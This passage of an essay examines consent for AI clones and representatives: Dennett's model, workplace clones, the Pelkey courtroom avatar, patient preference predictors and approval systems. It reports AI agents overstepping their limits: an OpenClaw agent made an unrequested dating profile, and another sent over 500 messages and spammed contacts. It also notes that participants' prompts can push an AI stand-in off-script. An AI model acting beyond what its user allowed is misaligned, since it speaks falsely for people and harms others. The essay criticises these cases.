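The trial is particularly useful because a description of a clone's purpose may not tell the person much about how it will behave. When Wellyanto and colleagues built their imitation of the lead author, an early version that drew only on his family's WhatsApp messages was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. He would presumably want to know how a clone would behave before it met his colleagues.

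But a short trial can't rule out rare errors. If Maria has 100 test conversations and finds nothing to reject, the true error rate could still be about 3%. If the error rate is p, the probability of N clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/N. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 clean conversations, with questions like those her clients will ask. A trial is better for finding habits, such as a tendency to offer opinions on politics.

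Asking again when the use changes also makes the original decision easier, because the person doesn't have to foresee every later use. Jeremy Allaire, for example, had already seen his bot's drafts when he opened it to Circle's employees. He made that change himself, so nobody needed to ask him. Circle would need to ask him before opening the bot to customers or keeping it after he left.

It is less clear whether a company must ask for consent again when it replaces the language model behind a clone. The audience and purpose stay the same, but the clone may answer quite differently. Danaher and Nyholm acknowledge that people will dispute what counts as a new use, but reply that consent has blurred boundaries in other areas too. A new model probably counts as a change of form, and offering a new trial would be a sensible minimum.

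### The Dennett model

Danaher and Nyholm work through the example of DigiDan, a language model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser made it, with his explicit consent, by training GPT-3 on his writings. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes how they tested it. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, the model produced four answers to each, and 425 participants tried to pick out his. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on his work were right 51% of the time, while people with no background in philosophy did little better than guessing.

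As far as Danaher and Nyholm can tell, the model meets all five conditions. Dennett agreed to the specific uses the researchers proposed, the experiment had some value, and the researchers were open about it and took precautions. Nobody needed the real Dennett to be there. Danaher and Nyholm add that meeting the conditions doesn't settle whether building the model was a good idea, though they think it probably was.

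The case is almost too easy a test of consent to unseen words, because Dennett could have read all 40 answers, four to each of ten questions, in an evening. If the researchers had opened the model to the public, he could not have read everything it produced. He also could not have relied on informed readers to catch its mistakes, since the experts mistook a machine's answer for his about half the time.

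Dennett also consented only to this experiment, not to AI imitations in general. He called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw making them. That view was consistent with helping with a small, openly labelled study, but a company that cited his participation as a reason to sell a Dennett chatbot would have badly misunderstood him.

### A consensus that weighs consent

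Nyholm and Eric Schwitzgebel also contributed to a broader proposal with 23 authors, *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026). It argues that people should judge duplicates as tools for specific contexts. Its two-tier framework rests on harm and proportionality, supported by four values: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. How much each value counts can vary between medicine, education, memorials and entertainment.

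Under the permissibility principle, using a duplicate is guaranteed to be permissible only if the duplicate has consent. Hurshman and colleagues instead treat permission as one value among several, with a weight that depends on the setting. This makes a classroom simulation of a historical figure easier to defend, but it could leave a living person unsure how much their refusal will count, especially if the expected benefit to others is large. The term "information permission" also sounds like permission to use someone's information, which is less than permission to speak as them. Maria might let a company analyse her emails but not want it to answer them.

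The framework came out of a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025. The title of Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues' earlier version, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025), included "an International Ethical Consensus", which became "towards an international consensus" in the published article. The new title is more accurate, because agreement among the experts at one meeting is poor evidence of what the people they want to protect would accept.

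### An agent joins a dating site

An AI can do more than a person agreed to, even when the permission was clear. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up an agent with the open-source tool OpenClaw to explore what it could do. He told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "and other platforms". According to *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, the agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, where agents look for partners on behalf of their users, and began screening potential dates. The profile promised that he would build someone a custom AI tool and then take them on a midnight ride to see the city lights.

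A dating site is literally another platform, and the agent guessed one of Luo's wishes correctly, since he told AFP that he is looking for love. But he hadn't asked it to look on his behalf, and he said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". A human assistant with the same instruction would almost certainly have checked with him first.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used OpenClaw for a daily news digest and then gave it access to iMessage. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Boyd had given the agent the technical ability to message anyone, but he had not thereby consented to whatever it sent. Software generally enforces only the technical setting, so a person who wants to limit what an agent may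 do has to find a setting that imposes that limit.

AFP found that one of the most popular MoltMatch profiles, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, without her permission. Chong had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. An expert told AFP that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake social media account with her pictures. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* describes a similar wrong in interactive simulations generally, where one person interacts with a version of another who is absent, may never hear of it and has no say in the terms.

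### Agreeing because the boss asked

Consent also has to be freely given, which is harder to establish when an employer asks for it. A gaming company in Shandong, China, built an AI clone of a human resources specialist who had left, using her chat logs and work documents. The clone answers routine questions, drafts invitations and makes spreadsheets. *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (City News Service, 2026) reports that she had agreed and found the idea "kind of fun", while a colleague called the clone "a bit dumb". *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes what appears to be the same system introducing itself as the digital avatar of a former employee.

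Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone forced her, and people may well enjoy leaving a copy of themselves behind. Someone leaving a job also has less to fear from saying no than someone hoping for a promotion. For many Chinese workers, training an AI replacement has become an implicit part of the job, according to Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026). It describes Xu Kejia, a Stanford student whose internship was officially to write animation scripts. Her real task was to teach an AI to write with a human feel, which often took longer than writing the scripts herself.

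Meta gave its employees even less choice when it began recording their mouse clicks, typing and screens in April 2026 to train AI agents. Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) says the monitoring started before Meta announced it, coincided with layoffs and had no opt-out. Unlike a clone, an agent that learns from thousands of people's clicks doesn't speak for any one of them. But an employer that records everyone without asking has also collected much of what it would need to clone an individual.

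We can judge whether an employee's consent is free by finding out what would happen if she refused. If she would lose her job, her agreement shows only that she needs the job. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a similar problem with Facebook. Germany's competition authority objected in 2019 that users had to accept extensive tracking to use a service that dominated the market. Collective agreements can help people who can't risk refusing alone. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made deals with two AI voice companies that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how their voices are used, although Pistilli and Trevelin find it unclear how much the deals will protect actors.

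Chen Tianhao, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, told The World of Chinese (2026) that the tacit knowledge workers develop on the job should in principle belong to them, and that contracts should define who may use it and to what extent. But employers have always kept some of what their staff learned, in handover notes and manuals, and a company could hardly function otherwise.

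It may be easier to separate the knowledge from the person. The Shandong company could have let an AI use the specialist's documents to answer questions without presenting it as her. The company would have kept most of the benefit, and nobody would have thought the answers were hers. If an employer also wants to use an employee's name and manner, it should ask for them separately, pay for them and agree on an end date.

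Developers who simulated Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese public figure, put the resemblance at only 50 to 60%. A resemblance that weak should worry anyone whose name is on the clone's answers. Some people think it shows that the danger is exaggerated, and it may reassure someone who fears for her job.

### The other people in the archive

Even if a clone's owner consents freely, the messages used to make it usually involve other people. Wellyanto and colleagues count 2,949 people in the lead author's archive who had not explicitly agreed to its use, including friends, colleagues and former partners. Some have since died. The clone could repeat what these people said in confidence, even though it doesn't speak for them.

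Wellyanto and colleagues report that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. The person at the other end gets no notice and can't opt out. Critics were mainly concerned about that person's privacy, not the user's. Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity explains this concern. On this view, information remains subject to the norms of the setting where someone shared it, so telling a friend about an illness doesn't authorise the friend to put it in a database.

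Requiring a person to get everyone's consent before using their own correspondence would be unreasonable. People have always answered questions using what friends told them, and some have let secretaries read their post. But a friend usually remembers that an illness was a secret, whereas a search for similar passages may bring it up because a stranger asked about hospitals. Using only the owner's side of each conversation wouldn't solve this, since "I'm so sorry about the diagnosis" reveals what the other person said.

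Wellyanto and colleagues replaced names with codes, retrieved messages instead of training a model on them, and destroyed the archive at the end of the study. A researcher watched every game, ready to stop it if the AI revealed anything about a third party, but it never did. These are good precautions for an experiment, but a researcher can't watch every conversation when a clone has 100 a day. Removing names also makes it harder for the system to recall useful facts.

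They suggest messaging platforms should handle permission, because a platform can notify the other person, respect a refusal for a particular conversation and cut off access later. OpenAI's plugin read a local copy of the messages, where the platform couldn't enforce anything. An opt-in request also can't reach someone who changed their number eight years ago. For old archives, limits on what a clone may repeat will probably protect more people than requests for consent.

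### Changing one's mind

In September 2024, many users of Facebook and Instagram reposted a notice beginning "Goodbye Meta AI", which denied Meta permission to use their data. Meta confirmed that the notice had no legal effect. Brooke (2025), in *Clones in the Machine*, sees it as a sign that people have much less control than they imagine. She also criticises researchers who downloaded the histories of more than 10,000 social media users and simulated their network to study misinformation. An ethics board had decided that the researchers did not need explicit consent because the posts were public. Brooke replies that a public post is different from a replica that acts as the post's author might.

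Her remedy is dynamic consent, in which people manage their permission over time instead of giving it once. A dashboard would notify them when someone uses their data, summarise the results and let them withdraw from future studies. For a clone like Maria's, it might show who can talk to it, which subjects are off limits and when anyone last changed the model.

Asking for consent too often risks what Pistilli and Trevelin describe as "consent fatigue", where people start agreeing without thinking. If a dashboard asked Maria about every conversation, she would soon agree to everything. It would be better to ask her only when the purpose, the audience or the underlying model changes. An expiry date on consent, which Bart Custers proposed in 2016, would also help people who forget that they agreed.

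What withdrawal achieves depends on how the builder made the clone and how far its words have travelled.

| What exists | What withdrawal can achieve | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and a searchable archive | The builder deletes them, and the clone stops | Copies that others made |
| A model fine-tuned on one person | The builder deletes the whole model | Copies that others made |
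| A general model trained on many people | The developer retrains it without the person's data, at great cost | Traces of the data until then |
| Messages that listeners have received | The person sends corrections | The messages, and whatever people did because of them |

Wellyanto and colleagues' clone is in the easiest category. Since they destroyed the archive and its index, they can't run it again themselves.

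For general models, researchers have developed methods of "machine unlearning". One of them, SISA, divides the training data into shards, trains a model on each and combines their answers. If there are 20 equal shards and Maria's messages are all in one, the developer has to retrain on at most about 5% of the data to remove them. But the developer must have built the system this way from the start, and each model learns from less material. Pistilli and Trevelin note that such methods are hard to use at large scale and can't take back text that is already in circulation. That text may become training data for other models, and each time it does, its link to the original permission weakens. They call this "consent decay".

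They conclude that the right to withdraw may, at worst, be meaningless. That is close to true for data in a general model, but it seems too pessimistic for AI representatives, because Maria mainly wants the clone to stop speaking in her name. A former spokesperson still remembers the company's business but no longer speaks for it. Similarly, a general model with traces of Maria's emails doesn't represent her, since nobody takes its answers as hers, although it could still leak something private.

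Being able to withdraw consent also avoids much of what Pistilli and Trevelin call the autonomy trap, where consenting now reduces a person's control later. A lease or a marriage also limits a person's later choices, and people enter into both freely. Consent to a clone becomes a trap when the person can't withdraw it, or when the clone has already changed how others treat them by the time they do.

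A person can do least about words others have already received. Luo had no matches when AFP reported on his profile, so he could presumably take it down without owing anyone an explanation. The profile with June Chong's photographs already had nine matches, and those people wouldn't learn from its deletion that she had nothing to do with it.

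## Who can give permission for someone who is dead or cannot decide?

Maria can try out her clone, restrict it and switch it off, but a dead person or a patient in a coma cannot. Someone else has to decide whether an AI may speak for them and what it will say. This is often a relative, who may know the person best but may also want something from the result.

### A dead man addresses the court

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona. A court threw out the first guilty verdicts, but a second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter in 2025. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had spent two years listing what she wanted to say at the sentencing. *After an Arizona man was shot* (Kim, 2025) reported that she got stuck when she tried to write her statement because she kept hearing what her brother would say.

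So Wales wrote every word of a statement for him. According to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025), her husband and a friend helped her turn it into a video. They used software to produce Pelkey's face and voice from family pictures and audio from an interview he gave months before he died.

According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the figure in the video began by explaining that AI had recreated him, and called the video a true representation of who he was. Real footage of Pelkey followed. The figure told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

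Judge Todd Lang told the family that he loved the video. They had asked for the maximum sentence, but he said they had still "allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it", according to KSL's *He was killed in a road-rage shooting*. He then gave Horcasitas ten and a half years, the most he could impose. The defence had asked for seven years. Prosecutors had asked for nine, according to the later appeal ruling, or nine and a half, according to reports at the time.

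Horcasitas appealed, although his lawyer had not objected at the hearing. The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to Pelkey, her brother, and believed he would have said these things. It also matched something Pelkey had written, which his brother had read out in court. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family added that the video was clearly credited as Wales's work.

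On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, explains that the judges accepted the real footage but objected to the synthetic part because it presented what Wales had imagined as coming directly from Pelkey. They held that no disclaimer could fix this. They couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they were sure Lang had relied on it.

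Lang will sentence Horcasitas again, but the court has not set a date. Wales says in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) that she is prepared to stand up and read the same script herself.

### Whose speech was it?

In most respects the video was Wales's speech. She wrote it and told Gault that she meant it to sway the judge. She could also speak for herself, and she gave a separate statement at the same hearing. The docket of the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) lists "S.W. et al." as crime victims with their own lawyer. But her brother's face and voice also gave the impression that he agreed with her script. He never had a view on how long his killer should spend in prison, so the video could only be a prediction of the view he would have had.

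Wales was careful about that prediction. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) covers a Harvard event on October 27, 2026, where she said she had left out of the script anything she wasn't absolutely sure her brother would say. She didn't make him forgive Horcasitas or ask for a particular sentence, because she didn't know whether he would have done either.

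Read literally, the script supports her account, because a man can believe in forgiveness without forgiving the person who shot him. But Judge Lang took it to mean that Pelkey forgave his killer. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* quotes him on Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas", and Gault's article also says that the avatar forgives his killer. Lang remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. Wales had left out both the forgiveness and the request because she was unsure, but Lang took the missing request as evidence of her brother's mercy. If Pelkey had been alive, Lang could have asked him what he meant.

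Lang knew he was watching an AI, and the words "as you saw it" suggest he also knew whose opinion it was. Yet he then treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's. This is only one judge's response at an emotional hearing, but it supports the appeal court's doubts about disclaimers.

Wales had a good reason for making the video. She was afraid that Lang would know her brother only from autopsy photographs and footage of the shooting, and she wanted him to see a person. Real recordings can also show the person, and the appeal court did not object to them. Wales also says that Lang has been unfairly reduced to a soundbite, because he talked for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, but the ruling quotes several references to it.

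It is hard to say whom the video helped. The victim's apparent forgiveness might have led to a shorter sentence, but Horcasitas got the maximum. Perhaps a likeable victim made the crime seem worse.

Kathleen Coleman, a Harvard classicist who spoke at the same event, objected that "Nobody is ever completely predictable", however sure a relative may be. This is true, but it is equally true of anyone who says "he would have wanted you to have this" at a funeral. If Wales reads the script in her own voice, the judge hears the same guess about her brother but can more easily wonder how she knows.

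### Can anyone wrong the dead?

The appeal court protected Horcasitas's right to a fair sentencing but did not decide whether the video had wronged Pelkey. Companies that simulate the dead raise that question more directly. O'Grady mentions Seance AI and Re;memory, which charge for avatars or chatbots built from a dead person's photographs, videos, posts and emails. Suppose a widow buys a chatbot of her husband, who hated sentimentality. It comforts her by telling her every night that she was the love of his life, and he is not alive to object.

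Epicurus argued that death can't harm us, because when it comes we no longer exist. If he is right, the chatbot can't harm the husband. Many philosophers reply that people can be harmed without ever feeling it. A man whose friends secretly despise him seems worse off even if he dies without finding out. Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that events after people's death can defeat their interests, such as their interest in a good reputation.

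It still seems odd that a chatbot built this year could harm someone who died five years ago. George Pitcher's answer, also from 1984, was that the person is harmed while alive, and the later event only makes this true. If the world had ended under Ronald Reagan's successor, Reagan would have been the second-last American president throughout his time in office, though nobody could have known it. Similarly, without changing the past, the chatbot could make it true that the husband spent his life caring about something that others would later disregard.

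Some philosophers, including Joan Callahan and James Stacey Taylor, deny that the dead can be harmed. They can accept Pitcher's point about what becomes true of a person but deny that this made the person's life worse. Even if they are right, people aren't free to do as they like with the dead. A company that ignored a dead man's written refusal would worry people who have made similar requests, and it might distress his children.

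Both sides can therefore agree that a clear refusal should hold, and most people seem to think so too. In a small American survey that Masaki Iwasaki published in 2023, a majority accepted a digital clone of a dead woman if she had agreed to it, but hardly anyone did if she had objected.

The philosophical dispute matters more for the widow's private chatbot, which no living person objects to. Pitcher's argument applies only if the chatbot would defeat a wish the husband had, and a man who died before such chatbots existed may never have had one. He probably cared about not seeming sentimental to strangers. It is much less certain that he cared how his wife consoled herself after his death, and she may well be the best judge of that.

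### Predicting what a patient would choose

When an adult patient is unconscious or otherwise can't make decisions about treatment, a relative or another surrogate usually decides for them. In many countries the surrogate must try to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. The main alternative is the best interests standard, under which the surrogate chooses the option that would do the patient most good.

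A patient can make this easier with an advance directive, a document listing the treatments they would accept or refuse. But most people don't write one, and directives often fail to cover what happens, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review of the arguments.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of a 26-year-old woman called S. Six months after her heart stopped, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no directive, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

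*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes an older proposal, made by Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014, to estimate what someone like S would choose by comparing her with other people. Researchers would survey thousands of people about imaginary medical situations, then model how the answers vary with age, religion, education and other traits. Critics replied that S might not be like the others, and that a decision about her should rest on her own values.

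Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on a patient's own writing, such as emails and posts, along with her medical records and, with permission, transcripts of her conversations with doctors. People who planned ahead could also answer questionnaires or play games that made them choose between, say, a longer life and a more independent one. Developers could give medical material more influence by training the model on it more times than on material such as her shopping history.

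The P4 would estimate which treatment S would choose, how strongly she would prefer it and how much she would want her family involved. It might predict that S would want feeding to continue even though most women of her age and background would not.

### Are relatives any better?

Relatives are poor at predicting what treatment a patient would want. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined studies that gave patients hypothetical treatment choices and asked their surrogates to guess the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better, nor did those who had discussed treatment preferences with the patient beforehand. Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best.

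Nobody had completed and formally tested a P4 by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They pointed to one similar system, which used somewhat different methods and reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. Two of the system's developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier called hopes for such systems overly optimistic.

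That is 2.6 percentage points better than the relatives in the 2006 review, but the comparison is weak because the patients and the questions were different. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a model would be right if it gave every patient the most common answer.

Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by the interview-based simulations of Americans, but a simulation that predicts someone's political attitudes may not predict their decisions about feeding tubes well.

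Starke and Jox warned that a P4 might fall back on the most common view in the model's general training. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that developers can fix and only experiments can assess. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had much the same fault, so the warning is worth taking seriously. This error would matter most for patients with unusual wishes, who are the people a personalised model should help.

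A P4 that was only as accurate as relatives could still be useful. Some patients have no relatives, and those who do may not want to burden them. Many relatives find it agonising to decide whether someone they love should live, and evidence from the patient's own words might make them feel less alone with the decision.

It is less clear whether patients would want a P4. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want, but that doesn't show that patients would trust a machine instead. In their 2026 reply, the researchers said they had not yet published their findings on how accurate a P4 would have to be before patients and relatives would use it.

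### A prediction is not a decision

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgment combines a factual question, what the patient would have decided, with the moral claim that the answer should determine the treatment. A personalised patient preference predictor (P4) could answer the factual question very accurately without establishing the moral claim.

Even if a model could predict a woman's vote with 99% accuracy, it would be wrong to let it fill in her ballot, because the ballot records a decision and she hasn't made one. Similarly, if S woke up and asked her doctors to stop feeding her, they should listen to her even if the P4 had predicted with 95% confidence that she would want to continue.

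Earp and colleagues reply that relatives are predicting too. If the patient can't decide, the only choice is between predictions, and it makes sense to use the best one. Some critics think that a machine can't respect a patient's autonomy because it can't appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody requires relatives to appreciate those reasons either. If a daughter correctly reports that her father would refuse a ventilator, doctors don't disregard her just because she never understood why.

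This answers the critics who trust a relative's guess but not a machine's. It doesn't show that a P4 could replace relatives, who can also question the doctors, change their minds and answer for the decision afterwards. Earp and colleagues mostly agree, and propose the P4 as one source of information for surrogates and doctors.

They also accept that patients may care how others work out their wishes. Someone might not want a model to read her old social media posts, even if it would guess her wishes correctly. They would let her exclude those posts or refuse a P4 altogether.

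The Arizona case suggests that, as a further precaution, a P4 should show relatives the evidence for its prediction. If it wrote "Please don't stop feeding me" in the patient's style, her parents would find this very hard to ignore, though it contains roughly the same prediction as "Her emails suggest she would probably want feeding to continue." As an example of such evidence, Earp and colleagues describe an email in which a man says he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. Relatives can check that he wrote it and judge whether he meant it.

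### When the grounds for permission conflict

The case of S becomes more difficult with some invented numbers. Suppose surveys show that 30% of similar women would want feeding to continue. A P4 that is right 70% of the time predicts that S would want this. Her husband says she would not, and her parents say she would. Assume that each side of the family is right 68% of the time, like the surrogates in the review. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these:

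new odds = old odds × P(report | she would want feeding) / P(report | she would not).

The survey gives odds of 30 to 70 that she would want feeding. The P4's prediction multiplies these odds by 70/30, which makes them even, a probability of 50%. Her husband's opinion multiplies them by 32/68, which lowers the probability to 32%. Her parents' opinion multiplies them by 68/32, which brings it back to 50%.

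The calculation leaves the doctors with roughly even odds. It also treats the reports as independent, though those from the P4, the husband and the parents may all be based on the same few remarks. More predictions of this quality probably won't settle the case, so someone needs the authority to decide.

If S had signed a form naming her husband as her proxy, he would have the authority to decide. He may be no better than her parents at guessing what she would want, but she chose him, and that choice is one of her few wishes that nobody has to predict. He should still try to decide as she would, and he should consider the P4's prediction. Without a form, agreement among her relatives would be reassuring, but five relatives who have spent six months talking to one another don't have five independent opinions. They may also have interests of their own, as Wales did when she wanted the maximum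 sentence.

A directive in which S clearly refused artificial feeding in this condition would be better still. It should normally prevail over her husband, her parents and the P4, because it records her own decision about the situation she is in. Suppose she became religious after signing it, and the P4 now predicts that she would want feeding. That is a reason to ask whether she told anyone she had changed her mind, but a prediction based on her recent posts should not override a directive she never revoked.

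Doctors can find even a clear directive hard to carry out if the patient is awake. Ronald Dworkin discussed a woman called Margo, who has Alzheimer's disease and seems very happy. He imagined that she had earlier asked doctors not to treat any other serious illness if she ever reached this state. He argued that they should respect the request because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should give more weight to Margo as she is now, enjoying her life and no longer holding that view. Doctors who relied on a P4 trained on Margo's old letters would in effect be following Dworkin, even if nobody had decided that he was right.

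Some critics of the P4 have suggested using it earlier, to draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. This would turn a prediction into an instruction, provided the person really considers it. Since people tend to accept AI drafts of their opinions with few changes, it would be safer to ask for their own answer first and show them the prediction afterwards.

The dead leave the same kinds of guidance, but their relatives rarely face a decision they can't avoid. Someone has to decide whether S's feeding continues, because even doing nothing is a decision, but a dead man's relatives don't have to simulate his speech. A best guess about his values can justify an unavoidable choice, such as how to bury him, but it is a weaker reason to generate new words in his name. Danaher and Nyholm's permissibility principle doesn't guarantee that simulating him without his consent is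 permissible, and the law on these questions is "deeply unsettled", as Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School said at the event with Wales. People who care what happens to their voice would do well to leave written instructions and name someone they trust to interpret them.

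## How can a person approve what the AI says?

Unlike patient S, who is unconscious, Maria can tell her AI what she thinks of its messages. She can read each one before it goes out, decide only the main points, set rules in advance, answer questions when the AI is unsure, or check the record afterwards. These options take different amounts of her time and let different mistakes through.

### Approving every message

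With prior approval, the AI shows Maria each draft and the name of its recipient, then waits for her approval before sending it. She can stop any message before a client receives it, so a client who relies on a promise can fairly assume that she made it.

People seem to want an approval step mainly for messages. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used a general-purpose AI agent. Those who wanted no interruptions while the agent searched their files still wanted to confirm an email before it went out. The paper recommends a preview like an email program's compose window. A preview could also highlight any price, date or promise in the draft, since Maria would probably regret missing those the most.

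Prior approval works only if Maria notices what is wrong, and in the choice-blindness experiments people missed at least half of the changes to their own stated opinions. Her approval also covers only the version she read, so if the AI shortens or translates the message afterwards, she hasn't approved the result. Prior approval is unworkable for a clone that has 100 conversations a day, or in a live discussion that moves too fast for her to read each message first.

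### Supplying the points and leaving the wording to the AI

Maria could instead decide what she wants to say and let the AI find the words. Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Say This for Me?*, tested this with SecondVoice, a system for people who hesitate to speak up in a group. Everyone wears a mixed-reality headset and sees a virtual character called Bob sitting at the table. It works as follows:

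1. The user marks a moment in the discussion and can tag it "agree", "question" or "disagree".
2. On a private display, they choose whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest, and pick the topic.
3. A language model offers three possible points. The user confirms one or asks for more.
4. The model rewords the confirmed point to suit the conversation.
5. Bob waits for a pause of 1.2 seconds, raises his hand and makes the point without naming its author.
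6. The system privately asks the author whether the remark was accurate, partially correct or not their view.

If someone questions Bob, he can briefly clarify the point but can't argue for it. The author has to choose any further reply.

Sixteen students tried the system in groups of four. Each group held one discussion with Bob and another with an anonymous text board that everyone could see. Eight students said they had used Bob to express something they didn't say aloud, compared with three for the text board, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.0625). The logs contain 13 remarks by Bob, which came from only five students.

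Four of those remarks led to related discussion within 20 seconds. When Bob raised a concern about water in a shipwreck exercise, four people began calculating quantities and debating how to collect it. Shen and colleagues saw nothing similar after the six posts on the text board, which one student called "pretty easy to overlook". Another student used Bob to raise a point, watched the group take it up and then joined in aloud. This is promising for people who would otherwise stay silent, but the study is tiny. Bob also differed from the text board in so many ways that the study can't show which difference mattered.

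The weakness is step 4, because the user approves the point before the model chooses the final words. In one case, Bob expanded a student's point into a longer claim, which the student marked as only partially correct after everyone had heard it. SecondVoice gave students no way to correct or retract a remark in public, and objecting aloud would have revealed whose point it was. Showing the user the final wording before Bob speaks would fix this but take more time, and one student already complained that Bob raised his hand after the group had decided.

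The suggested points can also limit what a person says. One student repeatedly asked for new suggestions but kept getting similar ones. A user in that position may settle for a point they don't quite hold, much as people writing with opinionated assistants ended up discussing whatever the AI suggested. The tag in step 1 helps a little, because it lets users record their own reaction before they see the model's suggestions.

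Leaving Bob's speech unattributed had other drawbacks. One student worried that somebody else might take credit for a good idea. Another felt uncomfortable when the group dismissed an opinion of hers that Bob had voiced.

### Standing permission and red lines

Standing permission saves Maria from deciding on each message. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave participants a simple version, in which they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. "Never" blocked that kind of action for the rest of the session.

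Someone like Maria, who is happy for the AI to confirm a meeting but not to announce her divorce, needs more than one rule for what it sends. She also needs red lines, which are subjects or acts that she always forbids. She might forbid the AI to discuss other clients, agree a price or write to her brother. Software checks each draft against these red lines, blocks any draft that crosses one and refers the matter to her. *In Whose Voice?* (Hwang, Siy and colleagues, 2024) examines agents that talk aloud in a person's name. Red lines are especially useful for these agents because nobody can approve each sentence of a live conversation.

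If the red lines exist only in the AI's instructions, the same model that writes a forbidden sentence also has to catch it. A separate check on outgoing messages, like Meta's Sentinel, is safer. The red lines also have to hold when a listener pushes the AI to cross them. *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (2025), which proposes AI stand-ins for people who miss meetings, warns that other participants' prompts could lead a stand-in to express things the absent person doesn't endorse.

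Current models are good at following clear rules. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three models scored between 97.3% and 100% on cases where a written policy determined the right decision. Red lines that bar a whole subject are harder to apply. "Maria is at the hospital on Thursday" reveals something about her health, or perhaps her mother's, without mentioning an illness. A refusal can also reveal more than Maria wants, for example if a client asks how she is and the AI replies that it isn't allowed to discuss her marriage. It would be better for the AI to give the same bland reply to every personal question.

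People may also put too much faith in rules they helped to write. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns in its full title that "participation may drive overtrust". Participants helped develop an agent to represent their preferences and could edit or delete its description of them. The researcher planned to compare the agent's survey answers with each participant's own. Maria could make a similar comparison by answering ten client questions herself before reading the AI's answers.

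### What people would let an agent share

People could easily write red lines about private information if they knew in advance what they were willing to share. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, asked 169 American adults about 60 imagined situations in which someone breaks ordinary privacy norms by sharing private information. In one, a person tells a mutual friend about the new routine of Emily, a survivor of partner violence.

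Each participant took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person whose information the sender was sharing. Some imagined that the sender would write the message, and others imagined that the sender's AI agent would send it automatically. For each of about ten situations, they read nine versions of the message and accepted or rejected each one. The versions combined three levels of detail with three levels of identification. The vaguest version mentioned "a friend of mine" with a healthier routine. The most revealing named Emily, the support group she had attended and the park where she jogged every morning.

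Delegating to an agent didn't significantly change how much people accepted overall or how they reacted to extra detail. But it made them less willing to accept identifying information, whether senders were sharing their own news or someone else's.

The change was particularly clear for people sharing their own news. Guo, Xu and colleagues modelled the log-odds of acceptance, meaning the logarithm of the probability that someone accepts a message divided by the probability that they reject it. For people who sent their own news themselves, the slope from anonymous to fully identified messages was 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero. For those using an agent, it was

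0.12 − 0.99 = −0.87.

So people who didn't mind naming themselves in their own messages did mind when an agent would do it.

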